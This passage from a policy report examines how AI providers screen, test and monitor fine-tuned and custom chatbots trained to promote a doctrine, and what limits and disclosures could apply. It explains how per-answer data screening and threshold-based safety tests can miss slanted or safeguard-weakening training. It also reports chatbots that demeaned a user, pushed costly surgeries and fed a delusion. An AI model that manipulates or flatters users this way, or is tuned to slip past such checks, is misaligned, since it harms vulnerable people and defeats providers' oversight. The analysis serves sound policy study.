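The Tinker terms also prohibit anything "harmful or objectionable (in our sole discretion)" and let either side end the agreement at any time for any reason. A company can therefore turn a customer away because of a viewpoint even if it has no rule against that viewpoint.

A religious or political group could break some clauses by accident. The Tinker terms prohibit uploading data that privacy law classes as sensitive. In the European Union, that includes information revealing an identifiable person's religious beliefs or political opinions. A church that trained a model on its members' signed testimonies could break this rule, whatever the testimonies said.

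OpenAI's November update added detail to another rule, unrelated to doctrine. Customers may not use OpenAI's models to write, select or grade training material for models intended as substitutes for its own. OpenAI's reason is that such training can pass on a model's capabilities without its safeguards. People who train a copy of GPT-4o on its old answers seem to be breaking this rule. It is less clear whether a chatbot that only discusses land taxes counts as a substitute for ChatGPT.

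### OpenAI's wind-down

The society could no longer fine-tune a model with OpenAI even if it followed every rule. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives the timetable:

| Date | Who can start a fine-tuning job |
|---|---|
| From May 7, 2026 | Only organisations that have fine-tuned with OpenAI before |
| From July 2, 2026 | Only those that have also used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
| From January 6, 2027 | Nobody |

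OpenAI explained the decision in an email to developers, which Sawers (2026) quotes in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*. The company wrote that newer models follow instructions much better, that "Prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", and that it therefore sees fewer uses that require fine-tuning. Sawers adds that Google and Amazon still offer fine-tuning of closed models to businesses.

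Existing custom models will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. It plans to shut down fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5, the kind Rozado made in 2024, on October 23, 2026. Customers can't download their custom models, but they can take the training data to another service.

### Screening the training data

OpenAI's remaining fine-tuning customers upload a file of at least ten examples, which automated software checks. One customer described a rejection in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a post on the company's developer forum. According to the error message, the file contained "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or was an attempt to make the model produce such answers. The customer had already run every example through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged none of them. The upload check may be stricter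 than the public tool, or it may look for different things.

The public tool still gives some idea of what this kind of software can detect. Its categories cover hate, harassment, violence, sexual content, self-harm and illicit acts, but not false claims or one-sided arguments. OpenAI has published a score for each category, with 1 being perfect, that reflects both how many violations the tool catches and how many of its alarms are correct. The tool scored 0.95 for sexual content, 0.79 for hate and 0.64 for threatening harassment.

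Microsoft's Azure cloud service also sorts problems in training data by type of harm. Its sample error message lists hate, self-harm and violence, and Microsoft doesn't charge customers for a job that fails at this stage.

A doctrinal training set can easily pass screening by software that examines answers one at a time. An answer arguing that a land tax is fairer than a wage tax breaks no rule, and neither do the other 199 answers in the set. The set is doctrinal because none of them takes the other side, which the software can't detect. Graham and colleagues' sets all passed OpenAI's screening. Stanford HAI (2024) reported that screening can also pass examples that weaken a model's safeguards.

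A provider could instead measure the slant of the whole file, but a skincare company's training data is also one-sided, and so is a diocese's. The provider would then have to decide which slants are acceptable, with little guidance from its terms.

### Testing the finished model

OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model before the customer can use it. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories for this test, most of them similar to the moderation tool's. One, "propaganda," covers "Praise or assistance for ideology that violates our policies." This category comes closest to a test of doctrine, but the usage policies contain no list of forbidden ideologies, so a model that praised Henry George should pass. A model that praised a terrorist group would presumably fail, because the policies prohibit terrorism and hate-based violence.

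If too many of a model's answers in one category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category it was. Its guide doesn't give the thresholds, but any threshold above zero will let through some models that occasionally give bad answers. If a test had 100 questions in a category and allowed five bad answers, a model that answers badly 3% of the time would have about a 92% chance of passing. It would then give about 30 bad answers for every 1,000 similar questions from the public.

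The safety test can also fail harmless models. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another forum post, a customer describes a model for planning data analyses that failed the test, although the same dataset and settings had earlier produced a model that passed. A reply said that OpenAI had issued an update to prevent this. A group whose doctrinal model failed might have trouble telling whether the cause was its doctrine, a few careless sentences or a bug.

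None of the 13 categories covers whether a model can still give the arguments against its maker's view, or whether its opinions on unrelated subjects have changed. Makers who want to know have to test for these things themselves.

### Monitoring after launch

The provider can keep checking a hosted model after launch. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) promised continuous automated safety tests of customers' models and monitoring of how people use them. Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes a similar process, in which automated classifiers look for suspicious activity and Google can log prompts when something needs further investigation. Thinking Machines reserves the right to monitor Tinker's customers but accepts no obligation to do so.

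According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a business whose chatbot runs on GPT-5 or later gets errors and a warning email if it repeatedly sends high-risk requests. If the requests continue, usually for another seven days, the business loses access to the model. OpenAI can also block one user of a chatbot without blocking the others. At present it may do this for suspicious activity in biology or chemistry, so the system isn't aimed at people with unusual opinions.

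OpenAI has enforced its political rules at least once. In January 2024 it banned Delphi, a start-up that had built a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, a congressman then running for president. Delphi had made the chatbot for a political group that supported Phillips. According to *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*, the group reportedly planned to try again with an open-source model. A ban can stop a chatbot quickly, but the customer keeps the prompts and documents and can use them with another model.

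### The GPT Store

Custom GPTs, such as Grant's The Architect, change only the prompt and the files that ChatGPT can consult, so the tests of training data and tuned weights don't apply. OpenAI has said that it reviews GPTs that users share, and that those in its public GPT Store go through a further automated and human review.

The journalist Molly White's *OpenAI featured chatbot is pushing extreme surgeries to “subhuman” men* describes Looksmaxxing GPT, which had got through the store's checks and was sixth in its Lifestyle section. The chatbot rated men's faces on a scale used on incel forums, where men blame women for their lack of sexual success. It told one man that his face was "subhuman" and recommended at least eight procedures, at an estimated cost of $50,000 to $200,000. It also presented the forums' beliefs about women as established science.

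White reported the chatbot to OpenAI. On June 2, 2025, the company replied that it had reviewed the content and decided "to not take action", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI removes incredibly grim, previously recommended chatbot suggesting invasive surgeries to men*. By June 5 it had removed the chatbot. White's article was public by then, but it isn't clear whether the publicity led to the removal.

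OpenAI withdrew the chatbot from everyone at once, which no one could have done with a downloaded model. But before that, it had promoted the chatbot and rejected a complaint about it. One case can't show how often the review fails, since chatbots that reviewers reject don't make the news.

The Architect would be harder for reviewers to judge. It told Grant that he had lived in Atlantis, which no clause in the usage policies obviously forbids. The rule against exploiting people's vulnerabilities might apply if the chatbot drew someone into a delusion, but a reviewer who looked only at its instructions and files probably wouldn't see that happen.

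### Customised viewpoints in the Model Spec

OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. It released a new version on October 29, 2026, alongside *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the spec's five core values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model's work within what OpenAI and the developer allow.

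This arrangement appears to allow a chatbot with a point of view. If the society told a model to argue for a land tax, it would be directing its own application. The values of honesty and human agency would limit how the chatbot argued. It should be truthful about the information it has and help visitors make their own choices, which would be hard to do while hiding every objection.

The new Model Spec doesn't seem to have changed the position much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found it largely similar to the old one, with the order of authority fundamentally the same and the firmest prohibitions unchanged. An earlier OpenAI announcement had endorsed intellectual freedom, the idea that AI should let people "explore, debate, and create without arbitrary restrictions".

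The Spec describes the behaviour that OpenAI trains into its own models. Fine-tuning can remove some of that behaviour, so the Spec is a better guide to how a prompted chatbot will behave than to how a fine-tuned one will. It does not apply to a Qwen model running on the society's laptop.

### After someone copies the weights

Tinker lets customers download models they fine-tuned from certain open-weight models. Once the society has downloaded its model, it can run its chatbot without Thinking Machines, and the company can't see the conversations. If either side ends the agreement, the customer normally has 30 days to download any weights still stored on Tinker, unless Thinking Machines ended it over a breach of its terms.

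The original model's licence may still apply. Qwen3-8B and Mistral Nemo have the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't restrict what people use a model for, so Adams didn't need Mistral's approval to turn Nemo into Enoch. Meta's licences for its Llama models prohibit certain uses, and Meta can end the licence of anyone who breaks the rules. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* covers both Google's health models and models derived from them, and it forbids generating content that encourages hatred.

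To enforce such a licence, the developer has to discover the breach, identify who committed it and perhaps go to court, where the defendant might dispute that copyright protects weights at all. The developer could enforce a licence against a company such as Gab, which has a known address and a public chatbot, but in practice it can't against an anonymous hobbyist who runs a model at home.

Hugging Face can take down a model's page or restrict access to it, as it did with GPT-4chan. This makes the model harder to find, and few people will search for a file that has disappeared. But it doesn't affect copies that people already have, and anyone with a copy can upload it again under a different name. If Hugging Face removed the Consumer Wellness Center's page, etemiz's copy of Enoch would stay online unless that was removed too.

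### The EU's compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that trained it. Someone who modifies a model can also become a provider. The European Commission's rough test, published in guidelines in July 2025, is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

Training compute is approximately

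operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

The 6 comes from about two operations per weight to process each token and four more to work out how the weights should change. Qwen3-8B has 8 billion weights and trained on about 36 trillion tokens, so

original training ≈ 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations

threshold ≈ one third of this ≈ 6 × 10²³ operations

The society's 200 examples, with four passes, came to 240,000 tokens:

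society's training ≈ 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 240,000 ≈ 10¹⁶ operations

The society's total is about 50 million times below the threshold. To reach it, the society would have to train on 12 trillion tokens, which would cost over $5 million at Tinker's price. Using LoRA lowers the total by about a third, which makes no practical difference.

Even a very large doctrinal project might stay below the Commission's threshold. If Enoch's training set really had 100 million pages of 500 tokens each, one pass through Mistral Nemo's 12 billion weights would have taken about 3.6 × 10²¹ operations. When a modifier can't know or estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission uses a fixed threshold, which for a model of this kind is one third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²². Enoch's training would have used about a ninth of that.

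A modifier who crossed the threshold would have to document the change, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the new training data. The summary could help the chatbot's users, but the modifier wouldn't have to show that the model is balanced or correct.

The Commission's compute measure is suited to finding people who have made a substantially different model, but it is a poor guide to how far someone has changed a model's opinions, since training on a few hundred answers can change them. Other parts of the Act don't depend on compute. The Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm, and a clause in Thinking Machines' policy closely follows that wording. It also requires chatbots to make clear that they are machines, unless this is obvious, but not to reveal that someone trained them to take a side.

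### Freedom to build and the case for limits

People are free to hold unpopular beliefs, write pamphlets about them and teach them to their children. A believer can reasonably argue that a chatbot is another way to share those beliefs. If companies or governments had to approve the beliefs first, small religions and political minorities would probably suffer most, because reviewers are more likely to find their views strange. In the United States, the First Amendment severely limits laws that single out a viewpoint, but it doesn't prevent a private company from choosing its customers.

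There is also an argument for having many different models. If most people use the same few chatbots, a slant or mistake in one of them can affect millions of conversations, and some leading models lean left on political questions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues against concentrating control of AI and for "AI that more people can access, understand, and help shape". A society with Catholic, socialist, libertarian and single-tax models might argue better than one in which everybody consults the same assistant. This benefit would be smaller if each person consulted only the model that already agreed with them.

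The strongest arguments for rules don't depend on whether a doctrine is true. Visitors may not know that a chatbot's maker trained it to endorse the maker's beliefs. Training can also weaken a model's refusals or its pushback against delusions, which the maker may not have intended. And unlike a pamphlet, a chatbot can reply to someone in danger, such as a diabetic who writes that she is skipping her insulin.

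Disclosure is the mildest of the proposed rules. The society could state on its website which model it started with and whether it used a prompt, retrieval or fine-tuning, and that it chose the training data to support a land tax. Many countries already require political advertisements to include the name of whoever paid for them, and nobody has to judge whether the advertisements are right.

Thinking Machines already requires customers who offer its models to the public to disclose "known material limitations or risks". Never presenting the other side seems to be such a limitation in a chatbot. But a maker like Adams, who calls his training data reality, would be unlikely to see it as one, so a rule would work better if it listed the facts to disclose.

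A notice might help only somewhat, because a chatbot can persuade people even when they know it is biased. But a notice would at least let a careful visitor discount the chatbot's agreement. A disclosure rule that applied only to small groups could also be unfair, since OpenAI and its competitors make choices about their models' opinions too. OpenAI already discloses some of its choices in its Model Spec.

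Testing would address the risks that a notice can't. The society could compare its model with the original on harmful requests, messages from deluded users and political questions unrelated to land. The same test would work for a flat-earth group or an astronomy club. A provider could run it automatically for customers who fine-tune on its servers, as OpenAI does for some harms. A volunteer group training a model at home would have to learn to run the test itself. A law could require the test, but compliance would be hard to check.

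The number of people a chatbot reaches might be a better trigger for such duties than the computing power used to train it. A rule based on reach would exempt a hobbyist such as etemiz and cover the operator of a large public service, who is also easier to find. It would miss a chatbot that seriously harmed a few people, but existing laws on fraud, incitement and unlicensed medical practice may cover some of those cases.

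Limits on which doctrines a model may endorse are much harder to defend. Regulators would need a list of forbidden beliefs, and they would sometimes choose wrongly. The ban would also be easiest to enforce against hosted services that cooperate with regulators. A determined group could avoid it by training an open-weight model at home, where nobody would test it.
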